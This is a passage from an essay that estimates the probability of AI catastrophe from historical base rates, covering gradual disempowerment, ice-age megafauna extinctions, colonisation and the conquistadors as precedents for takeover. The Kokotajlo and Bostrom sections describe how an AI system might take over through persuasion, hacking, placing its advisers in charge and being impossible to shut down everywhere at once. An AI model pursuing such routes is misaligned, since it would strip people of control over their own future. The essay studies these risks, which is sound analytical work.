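*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It also describes slow change, with no sudden jump in capabilities and no AI system plotting to seize power. But it argues that earlier technologies benefited people largely because economies and governments still needed people. Past machines made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. An AI that could do both would remove the reason for keeping a person involved.

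Kulveit and colleagues' main statistic is labour's share of American national income, which has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. This suggests that the economy kept needing human labour through electrification, cars and computers. Workers spent their wages, which led companies to produce what workers wanted. The researchers think governments also depended on people. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they had reasons to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even dictators needed human security forces, which might refuse an order.

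If AI supplied the labour, the taxes and the security forces, these reasons would weaken together. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose ground to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Redistribution could keep people fed, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people may live well but have less and less say, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to obtain basic necessities. They think an absolute loss could plausibly end in extinction.

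Good outcomes in the past are weak evidence against this argument. If people do well for as long as they are needed, history should look as it does, because they were needed in every earlier transition. It should look the same if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep finding new roles. The record is about equally probable on both views, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence in either. Even rising wages would not settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by work by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

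Better evidence would come from cases in which people stopped being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenues and so can give their citizens less attention. These states are only a partial test, because they still need people to run their ministries and armies. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Horses were replaced more completely, but people, unlike horses, start out owning the machines and writing the laws. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these advantages depend partly on human labour and could erode without it.

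The arguments in both papers also depend on how far AI progresses. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle, and asks what brain power will do once machines replace it too. That question matters less if AI stops short of replacing brain power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. People keep much of their bargaining power if progress stalls while important work still requires them.

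Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not give a number. One could estimate it by multiplying the probability that an economic transition makes human labour unnecessary by the probability that people then permanently lose their influence. Neither farming nor industry made human labour unnecessary, so the Jeffreys prior, applied to these two cases, gives 16.7% for the first probability. There are no cases for the second, so it gives 50%, and the product is about 8%. But a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and can direct machines to do the rest, would make the first probability close to 100%. The estimate would then rise towards 50%, which comes from the prior alone.

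## The arrival of a more capable species

Most of the largest land animals died out while humans were spreading across the world. Humans acted on their own aims, whereas the engines that replaced horses had none, and people decided how many horses to keep. Many people who put a high probability on AI catastrophe have the spread of humans in mind. This comparison produces the highest extinction figures in Freitas-Groff's collection, but it also produces figures below 0.1%, depending on which newcomers and which victims he counts.

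### From fossils to a percentage

Roughly half of all mammal species weighing more than 44 kg (megafauna) died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, along with two-thirds of the genera, according to *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*, a study of large animals in Asia. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* puts the loss of genera at about 101 of 150, or 67%. Freitas-Groff uses the shares of species and genera lost as estimates of the chance of human extinction.

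Some of these species would have died out anyway. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt puts the normal rate at about one extinction per species per million years, which would have removed about 4% of species over 40,000 years. Subtracting that from 50% leaves 46%.

The choice of which animals to count as possible victims matters more. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024) that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived, a loss of 81%. Very few species between 1 and 9 kg died out. Freitas-Groff also gives a figure of 34.1% for large and medium-sized mammals together.

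People weigh enough to count as megafauna, and they breed slowly, as most of the species that went extinct did. But body weight probably wouldn't matter much to an AI system. In other respects people are more like rats, which are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. A reference class of species with those traits would have a much lower extinction rate over the same period.

Freitas-Groff's figure of 15.9% for mammals of every size is a forecast of the share of species that will be extinct within a century, based on each species' current conservation status. Far fewer species have already gone extinct. Steinhardt cites an estimate of a few percent in the past 500 years.

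### How many newcomers to count

All of these percentages come from the arrival of one species, *Homo sapiens*. Freitas-Groff thinks humans are probably the most useful comparison for superhuman AI, but he also wants to give weight to other intelligent animals that, as far as he knows, have never driven another species extinct. He therefore averages the losses over a larger group that includes these animals.

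There are eight living species of great ape, including humans. If half of the megafauna died out after humans arrived and none died out because of the other seven species, the average loss per great ape species is 50% divided by 8, or 6.25%. Averaged over about 450 primate species, the loss is 0.11%. A second version of the calculation uses genera instead of species, dividing 50% by the four genera of great apes or the 72 genera of primates.

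| Animals counted as possible victims | After humans arrived | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species (projected) | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Freitas-Groff chose great apes and primates because many of them use tools and have large frontal lobes. He also thinks their numbers roughly match the number of animal species whose brains are at least as large, relative to body size, as a gorilla's or a whale's.

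The averages describe what happens when a fairly clever animal evolves. Superhuman AGI would by definition be on the human side of whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. The seven harmless apes are therefore weak evidence about AGI, and dividing by 450 primates is very hard to justify.

Leaving out the other apes creates a different problem, because humans are then the only newcomer. The 150 genera all faced the same species, just as the workers in the last section all went through the same industrialization, so they are evidence about only one arrival. That isn't enough to tell whether humans were unusually destructive for a species of their intelligence. The other apes do at least show that destructiveness doesn't rise steadily with intelligence. Gorillas and orangutans are far more intelligent than most animals, but they are not known to have caused any extinctions.

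Some of the zeros in the average may also be wrong. Freitas-Groff counts only living species as newcomers, which leaves out the extinct relatives of modern humans. Svenning and colleagues describe emerging evidence that these relatives began the loss of large animals before *Homo sapiens* spread. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* lists overhunting by early humans, drought and changes in vegetation as possible causes of much older African losses. If one or more earlier human species did drive animals extinct, a class of human-like newcomers would contain several destructive members, and its average would be well above 6.25%.

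A new organism doesn't need intelligence to cause a mass extinction. Freitas-Groff mentions cyanobacteria, which may have triggered a global freeze, and burrowing worms, which may have wiped out some of the earliest animals. He doesn't turn these cases into a rate. That would require counting the new organisms that wiped out nothing, and there must have been an enormous number of them.

### Introduced mammals and island birds

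Mammals that people have brought to islands form a reference class with many separate cases. Rats and cats, though not superintelligent, can do things that the local animals have never had to deal with. Using a 2004 study of island birds by Blackburn and colleagues, Freitas-Groff estimates that each species of predatory mammal introduced to an island raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and that each plant-eating species raises it by zero. He separately estimates about 0.3% for invasive mammals in general.

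These rates are for one newcomer, but many islands received several. If the effects simply add up, ten predators would raise a bird's risk by nearly six percentage points. This combined risk may be the better comparison if many developers release different AI systems.

The contrast between predators and plant-eaters suggests that the newcomer's needs matter as well as its abilities. Goats don't eat birds, though they could wipe out a bird species by destroying its habitat. The average for introduced mammals therefore depends on how many of them eat birds. The bird data don't show whether an AI system would have any reason to harm people.

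Even a new predator usually leaves some of its prey alive. According to Steinhardt, this is because prey evolve better defences as the predator improves, and because a predator that eats most of its prey begins to starve, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. He concludes that predators usually cause extinctions only when they enter a place where the prey lack suitable defences and when they also have other food. Humans met both conditions in much of the world. They hunted in groups, made weapons and ate so many kinds of food that they could wipe out one species while living on others.

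The second condition has a fairly clear equivalent for AI. Today's systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. A system that killed everyone while it still needed this work would soon stop running. This dependence protects people only until machines can do the work themselves, and it doesn't prevent a system from controlling people whose labour it still needs.

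### Ice-age years and computer years

Freitas-Groff combines the human, ape, primate and invasive-mammal figures into a weighted average risk of 6.69% over fifty years. His weighted geometric mean is lower, at 0.52%, because it gives much more influence to very small figures, such as those for primates. Another table in the same document lists the two averages as 8.24% and 0.91%.

The fifty-year limit is a problem because the ice-age extinctions took far longer. Svenning and colleagues estimate that those in the Americas began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued until as late as 7,000 to 5,000 years ago. Hardly any species would have disappeared within fifty years of humans arriving. If superhuman AI changed the world only as quickly as ice-age hunters did, the fifty-year risk based on humans would be close to zero, and Freitas-Groff sets it to exactly zero on that assumption.

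His other assumption is that the speed of extinction depends on how much computation the newcomer performs. He estimates how many computations all human brains had carried out by the time of the megafauna extinctions, using population data and per-brain figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He then uses Cotra's forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive, and how much computation it will have used by then, to estimate a 24.7% chance that it could match that total within ten years. This reduces the 67% rate for genera to 16.5% over ten years. He leaves the rate at 67% over fifty years.

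The final average depends heavily on the weight given to each assumption. His average in the summary is 8.91% with no time limit. The fifty-year figure of 6.69% is three-quarters of that, which implies that he put about three-quarters of the weight on computation and a quarter on ordinary years. Equal weights would give about 4.5%, and ordinary years alone would give almost zero.

Counting computations assumes that the hunters were limited by how fast they could think. They also had to walk to new valleys, find animals and raise children, and thinking faster would not have made the children grow up sooner. An AI system would face similar delays if it had to build factories or win people over, and Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason to keep giving some weight to time measured in ordinary years. The method could also overestimate how long AI would take. Ice-age hunters were presumably trying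 to eat rather than to cause extinctions, so most of their computation did not contribute to extinction, and a system that set out to kill people could need far less computation.

### Sudden and gradual arrival

The rate was 50% worldwide but differed greatly between continents. The table uses counts of large mammals from Our World in Data, a research and data website.

| Region | Kinds of large mammal before the losses | Died out | Share |
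|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| South America | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| North America | 47 | 34 | 72% |
| Eurasia | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| Africa | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Steinhardt's explanation is that animals in Africa and much of Eurasia had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for hundreds of thousands of years, as people slowly became better hunters. Animals in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters without that preparation. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same contrast to AI and suggests that people who develop alongside the technology may find ways to reduce the danger. On this reading, someone who expects AI to arrive suddenly should start from a rate of 72 to 88%, and someone who expects a gradual arrival should start from 21 to 35%.

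But Africa's low rate may partly reflect when the count begins. According to Svenning and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa had lost all its sabre-toothed cats long before *Homo sapiens* existed, and its largest plant-eaters had been declining since about then. A count that starts 50,000 years ago leaves out these earlier losses. If early humans caused them, gradual contact may have spread the extinctions over a longer period without preventing many of them.

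It's also unclear whether people could adapt to AI as African animals adapted to humans. Those animals grew warier over thousands of generations, because the warier ones were more likely to survive and breed. People can adapt much faster, by changing their laws and habits within a few years, but AI systems are also changing much faster than ancient hunters did.

### How much was the climate's fault?

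The base rate of 50% also assumes that humans caused the extinctions. The climate changed sharply in the same period, and researchers have argued for decades about whether humans or climate mattered more. If the climate caused most of the losses, the extinctions are weak evidence of how a more capable species affects others.

The global pattern of extinctions points mainly to humans. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) mapped losses among all mammals over 10 kg by country and found that their severity closely followed the history of human settlement. Svenning and colleagues add that earlier ice ages were at least as harsh but killed no comparable share of large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished from both.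 The extinctions also happened at very different times in different places, which a single change in climate can't easily explain. Australia and New Guinea lost most of their large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, Madagascar lost its large animals about 1,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its large animals about 600 years ago.

Genetic evidence from the surviving species fits this account. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes and found that 91% had declined. The timing of the declines matched the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than it matched changes in climate.

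Work published since 2025 hasn't settled the dispute. *Destructive by nature?* points out that archaeologists have found few sites where human remains or tools lie alongside megafauna remains, and that two recent modelling studies reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the extinctions to humans and the other to the climate. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of past warming episodes, finds evidence that environmental change made large animals more vulnerable, and notes that researchers have been able to date few extinctions directly. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* calls the evidence for South America inconclusive.

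One possible trace of ancient butchery has also become doubtful. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examined a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia. Contrary to an earlier study, it concludes that someone probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or turned to stone, perhaps while collecting fossils. People may still have hunted the animal, but the bone is no longer evidence that they did.

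This dispute affects the probability of AI catastrophe less than the choice of newcomers does. If the climate caused half of the extinctions, the rate for megafauna species would fall from 50% to 25%. Averaging over the great apes divides the rate by eight, and averaging over primates divides it by 450. Even if the climate caused 80% of the extinctions, the rate would be 10%, which is higher than any of Freitas-Groff's Jeffreys estimates for inventions.

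### The other human species

Other human species competed with our ancestors more directly than mammoths did, because they ate similar food and needed similar shelter. Their situation may therefore have been closer to ours if AI systems could do everything people do and competed with us for land and energy. All the other human species have disappeared. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post argues that the human lineage outcompeted every other large-brained, upright ape of the past seven million years, and that advanced AI could do the same to us.

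Freitas-Groff left this reference class out of his calculation. He counted about 18 species in the genus *Homo* and found perhaps one, the Neanderthals, that *Homo sapiens* may have driven to extinction. He thought the evidence that humans also wiped out *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, was weak. The best study he found attributed most of the disappearances to climate change. One in 18 is 5.6%, within the range of his averages for other species. He thought this figure too uncertain to report separately, but it persuaded him to give more weight to the species comparison as a whole.

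The denominator of 18 is probably too large, because several of these species died out before *Homo sapiens* existed. If only five were still alive when modern humans reached them, for example, one extinction caused by them would give a rate of 20%, and two would give 40%. The numerator is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the remaining species would have survived without modern humans.

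Interbreeding makes extinctions even harder to count. Many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so the Neanderthals left descendants, although they no longer exist as a separate people. Freitas-Groff does not count a species as extinct in the relevant sense if it merged into the larger human population. That is reasonable for a study of fossils, but people and machines cannot interbreed. If a species would have died out completely without interbreeding, counting it as a survivor makes the danger to humanity look smaller than it is.

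In ecology, the principle of competitive exclusion holds that close competitors cannot share a habitat. Freitas-Groff notes that some arguments about AI resemble this principle, and that it seems to have little empirical support. Similar species often live side by side, for instance by feeding at different times or on different parts of the same plant. The disappearance of the other human species is therefore better evidence about humans than about competition in general.

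### Why some people get close to 100%

None of the extinction rates so far is close to 100%. The same history gives a near-certain rate only if one counts an outcome other than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom argued that if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way.

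Gorillas count as survivors in the fossil-style calculation because they are not extinct. If the outcome is instead a species losing control over what happens to it, gorillas count as a loss, as does nearly every other large wild mammal. About 47% of living mammal species over 10 kg are threatened with extinction, according to Svenning and colleagues, and another 12% or so are close to being threatened. Many of the rest live in places where people have decided to let them live.

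Even the success stories show this dependence. Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the 1960s and its bison by more than 16,000%, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater public tolerance. The wolves are doing well because people stopped killing them, and people could start again. Aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, are extinct, but their domesticated descendants survive in huge numbers on farms, where people control how they live and die.

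A rate near 100% therefore covers gorillas, wolves and cows, whose lives differ enormously. The rate is an estimate of the chance that humanity would come to depend on a more capable species, not the chance that it would be killed or treated badly. Whether dependence is an existential catastrophe is partly a question of values. Dependence may matter little to wolves, which never planned their future, but many people would regard permanently losing the ability to plan theirs as a catastrophe, even if they lived comfortably.

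The figure also depends on how one measures control. Freitas-Groff tried several measures of the resources that humans have taken over. People use about half of the world's land, and he gets 100% if he extrapolates the growth in land use far enough. But humans and their domestic animals make up only about 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all biomass. The survival of rats and mosquitoes, despite centuries of efforts to get rid of them, also suggests that human control is limited.

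Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, thinks the argument from animals is "suggestive, but far from airtight". In a passage that Freitas-Groff also quotes, he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. In the terms used above, one of eight great ape species (12.5%) has gained control over the others, as has one of about 450 primate species (0.2%).

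Bostrom's supporters can answer that chimpanzees cannot farm, write or build traps that their grandchildren learn to improve. If a species gains control only once it can build on what earlier generations learned, mice were safe from chimpanzees because chimpanzees never reached that point, which AGI would reach. If humans gained control through some other advantage, such as hands, large numbers or hundreds of thousands of years in which to spread, an AI system might match human intelligence without gaining human power. Today's AI systems have no hands, but they can be copied far faster than people can have children.

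People may get to design AI, choosing its goals, testing it before release and keeping the means to shut it down, whereas no animal in these classes had a part in making the species that displaced it. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason why his species figures might be too high for AI. The advantage is smaller if developers can't choose a system's goals precisely. They train modern systems by rewarding good results, and a system can get good results for reasons its developers did not intend, much as evolution favoured animals that had offspring without giving them that aim. Freitas-Groff has no firm view but leans slightly towards thinking his figures are too low, because a system that can improve itself might move much further ahead of people than people ever did of mammoths.

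## Contact between unequal societies

The history of contact between human societies may be a closer guide to how humanity would fare against superhuman AI than the hunting of mammoths, because people, unlike mammoths, can negotiate with a stronger group and copy its weapons. Such contact has no standard base rate. Freitas-Groff has no class for colonial contact, and he left out the projected loss of minority languages because much of it comes from assimilation rather than death, as when the grandchildren of Quechua speakers speak only Spanish.

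Anyone who wants a base rate therefore has to build one. A natural case to count is the first sustained contact between two societies with a large technological gap. The outcomes that matter here for the weaker society are the death of all its members, the death of most of them, and the loss of its power to govern itself.

### How often societies lost their sovereignty

Lost sovereignty is the easiest of the three to count. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 present-day countries that hold 95.4% of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them (83%) at some point. The Jeffreys prior gives almost the same figure, 92.5 / 112.

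How a single country is classified barely changes this rate. Ertan and colleagues count Ethiopia as colonised, although Italy held it only from 1936 to 1941. They count Taiwan as never colonised, despite small Spanish and Dutch settlements in the 1600s. Reversing either classification would change the rate by about one percentage point.

The choice of empires matters more. Of the 19 countries that Western Europeans never colonised, seven in Central Asia and the Caucasus came under Russian rule, and Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan. Adding these nine gives 101 of 111, or 91%. But Japan and Korea had been in contact for well over a thousand years, so Japan's conquest of Korea hardly fits the definition of a case.

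A strict definition would also leave out societies that were about as advanced as Europe. Ertan and colleagues cite Jared Diamond's view that China, Korea, Japan, Ottoman Turkey, Persia and Mughal India had reached similar levels of development around 1500. Without the six corresponding countries, the count is 91 of 105, or 87%.

Measuring land gives a similar result. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman calculates that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. Publishers Weekly's review describes this as the share controlled by "Europeans or their descendants", which would include Europe itself. Europe has about 8% of the world's land, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, so Europeans would have controlled (84 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 83%, of the rest. If the 84% excludes Europe, the share is 84 / (100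 − 8), or 91%.

Some people would count dependence as a loss, which brings the rate close to 100%, as it did with the gorillas. Peter Turchin argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a blog post about Hoffman's book, that the few places that escaped colonisation, such as China and the Ottoman Empire, weren't truly independent either. For China, he cites the two Opium Wars.

If the loss has to be permanent, the rate is much lower, because most colonies later became independent. But in many of them, the people who gained independence were the colonisers' descendants. As a rough measure of lasting displacement, Ertan and colleagues report that in 11.5% of all countries, including European ones, people who lived there in 1500 account for less than 10% of the current population's ancestry. The rate of permanent loss of control is probably higher, since settlers' descendants also took power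 in countries such as Peru, where much of the population has Indigenous ancestry.

The 83% is also a total over about 450 years. If the risk had been constant, a country that was still independent would have had about an 18% chance of losing its sovereignty over the next fifty years.

### How many people died

The heaviest known losses followed European contact with the Americas. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) tried to measure them in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*. According to Business Insider, they divided the Americas into 119 regions, collected every published population estimate for each, and arrived at 60.5 million people before contact. About 90% of the population, some 55 million people, had died by 1600. Pruitt (2019), writing for History.com, lists disease, warfare and slavery among the causes.

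The population of the Americas in 1492 is uncertain. *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (The World, 2019) explains that some earlier scholars got very low totals because they relied on colonial records made after epidemics had struck. Others got very high totals because they made generous assumptions about how many people had paid tribute or how fast they had died. The share who died is less sensitive to these choices than the total. If the Americas had held only half as many people in 1492 and the same number were alive in 1600, the loss would still be 82%.

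The 90% death rate applies to the Americas, and most societies in Africa and Asia suffered nothing comparable. The Americas contain about 25 present-day countries with more than half a million inhabitants. If all of them count as cases of severe loss and no other country does, the rate is about 25 of 111 countries, or 23%. Including Australia and some Pacific islands would raise it a little. Counting people instead of countries gives a lower rate. If the 55 million deaths were 10% of humanity, the world had about 550 million people. Excluding Europe's 70 to 88 million, about 12% of the rest died.

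More than five million Indigenous people were still alive in the Americas in 1600, and tens of millions live there today. Many people in Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic descend from the Taíno, whom older histories often called extinct. At the scale of present-day countries, contact seems never to have killed an entire population. With a Jeffreys prior, zero cases in 111 gives an estimated probability of 0.45%.

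That figure would be higher if each people counted separately. Most of these countries were home to many peoples, and some small communities lost every member to violence and disease. There is no full list of the peoples who existed in 1492, so nobody can calculate the rate properly.

| Outcome | Denominator | Number affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the whole population | 111 non-European countries | 0 | 0.45% (Jeffreys prior) |
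| Death of most of the population | 111 non-European countries | about 25 | about 23% |
| Death of an individual by 1600 | 60.5 million people in the Americas | about 55 million | about 90% |
| Colonisation by Western Europe | 111 non-European countries | 92 | 83% |
| Colonisation by Western Europe, Russia or Japan | 111 non-European countries | 101 | 91% |
| Under 10% of current ancestry from people present in 1500 | All countries | not given | 11.5% |

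### Societies that kept their independence

Ertan and colleagues also tried to explain why some countries escaped colonisation. They measured development in 1500 by how long a country had had farming, how long it had had a state, and whether its people used technologies such as writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. Western Europeans were less likely to colonise the more developed countries, and took longer to colonise those they did. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), reports the same pattern.

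None of the 19 exceptions is in the Americas or Oceania, where the gap in technology was widest. A forecaster who expects AI to be at least as far ahead of people as Spain was of the Aztecs could use only the countries in the Americas. All of these roughly 25 countries lost their sovereignty, which gives a probability of 98% with the Jeffreys prior.

Technology only partly explains which countries Europeans colonised. The three measures of development account for about a quarter of the variation. Distance from Europe, latitude, land barriers and malaria account for about half on their own. Places that Europeans could reach only overland, such as Afghanistan and Mongolia, were much more expensive to attack. Distance would give people little protection from an AI system already running in data centres around the world.

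For long periods Europeans could trade with other societies but not conquer them. In the sixteenth century the Ottoman, Safavid, Mughal and Ming empires ruled much of Asia, and Europeans could not easily defeat them. In the seventeenth century the rulers of Oman drove the Portuguese out of Oman and Zanzibar. Europeans held outposts on the African coast for centuries before they saw much of the interior. Their scramble for African colonies began more than three hundred years after they started competing for the Americas.

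Someone estimating a base rate in 1700 might have concluded that contact with Europe usually led to trade. Many of the societies behind that estimate later lost their independence, as Europe's technological lead grew and some of their own states weakened. For the same reason, peaceful coexistence with today's AI systems is weak evidence that people could coexist peacefully with more capable ones.

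The best-known exceptions took deliberate steps to stay independent. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, its leaders imported Western weapons, machinery and legal ideas, and within a few decades Japan had its own empire. Siam, now Thailand, gave up territory and signed unfavourable treaties but kept its own government, partly because Britain and France both found it useful to have an independent country between their colonies. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with the help of imported rifles.

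People could try similar strategies with AI, using systems they trust to defend against ones they don't. But while Japanese engineers could learn everything that British engineers knew, people might never understand a superhuman system well enough to build an equal that they control.

### The argument from the conquistadors

Most colonised countries lost their independence to states with far more resources than a single expedition. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests by small groups to argue that an AI system might not need a state's resources to take over.

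Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, but he captured its capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and then ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized a string of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

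Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and knows little about its opponents. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the Spaniards must have had some advantage besides weapons. He guesses that it was better strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience. Pizarro, for example, could imitate Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for more than a century. On this view, an AI system would need only a similar edge over people, perhaps in hacking and persuasion, and might not need new physical technology.

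Critics replied that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault on Tenochtitlan, killing people on all sides, and the Inca empire was in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but removed the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

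The Portuguese case partly supports him, since neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. But Afonso was trying to hold ports, and capturing a port is much easier than conquering an empire. His victories don't show that 500 Spaniards could have taken over a healthy and united Mexico.

Local allies were at least as important as disease. By the final assault Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala and other city-states that had their own reasons to bring down the Aztecs. They may well have seen it as a war between Mexican powers in which they had recruited foreign help. Their side won, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

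Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial and thinks this makes the comparison with AI more worrying. He imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. This scenario requires only that people want an advantage over other people, not that anyone side with machines against humanity.

It's less clear why the Spaniards won, since they were also divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought each other. Kokotajlo argues that diplomatic skill partly explains why no local ruler exploited these quarrels, but that other things mattered more.

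The Spanish may have won because more of them could keep arriving, while nobody in Peru could attack Spain. The Inca ruler Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and still failed to retake his capital. Even then, the Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival. An AI system that people could not shut down everywhere at once would have a similar advantage, because it could recover from defeats.

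### Why famous conquests give too high a rate

Kokotajlo's three cases can't provide a base rate because he chose them for their success. Suppose that 100 small expeditions set out, and 10 conquer an empire while 90 fail. If people remember nine of the successes and only nine of the failures, the success rate among the remembered expeditions is 50%, although the true rate is 10%.

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He thinks three conquests of separate empires, by people from the same small region in the same period, are too many for coincidence. He reports that he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, but predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, and then found it. That is some evidence that Spanish and Portuguese expeditions had a real advantage. But because he was looking for another success, his search could not show how many expeditions had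 failed.

He claims there were few failures, but some are easy to find. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom survived to reach Mexico.

The 83% figure is less selective, because Ertan and colleagues included the countries that escaped. But they studied only the centuries in which Western Europe was expanding. Power (2019) points out in *Disputing how Europe conquered the world* that eleven hundred years ago Europe was a backwater, behind the Middle East, India and China. Those societies ruled only Europe's southern edge at the time. In the thirteenth century, the Mongols conquered Chinese and Persian cities that were richer and more technologically advanced. Including such cases would lower the rate.

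The 111 countries are also far from independent cases. A handful of neighbouring states did nearly all the colonising, with similar ships and guns, and often drew the borders that now separate the cases. The count splits a single wave of expansion into many cases, which makes 83% look more precise than it is.

### Which causes could apply to AI

Disease explains much of the population loss in the Americas but far less of the lost sovereignty elsewhere. Excluding the roughly 25 American countries, Western Europeans still colonised about 67 of the remaining 86, or 78%. In Africa, malaria and yellow fever often protected local societies by keeping Europeans out of the interior. AI systems don't carry germs by accident, so a forecaster who also thinks they would never release a pathogen on purpose has good reason to discard the 90% death rate, but much less reason to discard the sovereignty figures.

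Hoffman argues that Europe was able to conquer other societies because its rulers were constantly at war with one another, in what he calls a tournament, and kept improving their weapons to stay ahead. He doesn't think that disease, geography or the Industrial Revolution can explain the conquests. According to an H-France review, he also considers gunpowder technology insufficient, since the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians had early access to the same weapons.

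AI companies also compete with one another, which could make their systems much more capable. In Europe, though, the competitors themselves gained the power. Competition between AI companies would lead to an AI takeover only if the companies lost control of their systems. If they kept control, the better comparison would be the conquest of some people by others.

Colonisers' aims also affected what happened to the people they conquered. *Land productivity and colonization*, a study of 136 present-day countries, links colonisation to how productive the land was. Ertan and colleagues note that places with a long history of farming, such as India and Egypt, had little open land for European settlers, while Canada, Argentina and Australia had plenty. Britain ruled India largely for its trade and taxes, which depended on the people living there. In Australia, settlers wanted the land itself and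 drove out many of the people using it. An AI system that no longer needed human labour would be closer to the settlers in Australia than to the British in India.

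## Comparing and pooling the figures

Based on the same 111 countries, the history of colonisation gives an 83% chance that a weaker society loses its independence and a 0.45% chance that its whole population dies. Figures for the other classes also differ greatly depending on what one counts. The table shows all four classes, with known extinction threats listed separately from inventions.

| Class | Extinction | Share of what, over what period | Disempowerment | Share of what, over what period |
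|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% on average | Risk from one threat, 50 years | No figure | |
| Past inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | Threatening inventions or categories, 50 years | No figure | |
| Farming and industrialization | 12.5% to 16.7% | Two or three transitions, no time limit | 0% or about 90% | Humanity as a whole, or self-employed Americans, about 200 years |
| A more capable species | 0.04% to 67% | Mammal species or genera, mostly over about 40,000 years | 0.2% to nearly 100% | Primate species that gained control, or large wild mammals that lost it, no time limit |
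| Contact between unequal societies | 0.45% | 111 non-European countries, about 450 years | 83% to 91% | The same countries and period |

### Changing the outcome

The figures for extinction and disempowerment together run from almost zero to almost 100%. Every figure above 67% is for disempowerment, so counting only extinction lowers the top of the range to 67%. That shortens the range by about a third in percentage points but by very little in relative terms, because 67% is still about 12,000 times the average for known threats.

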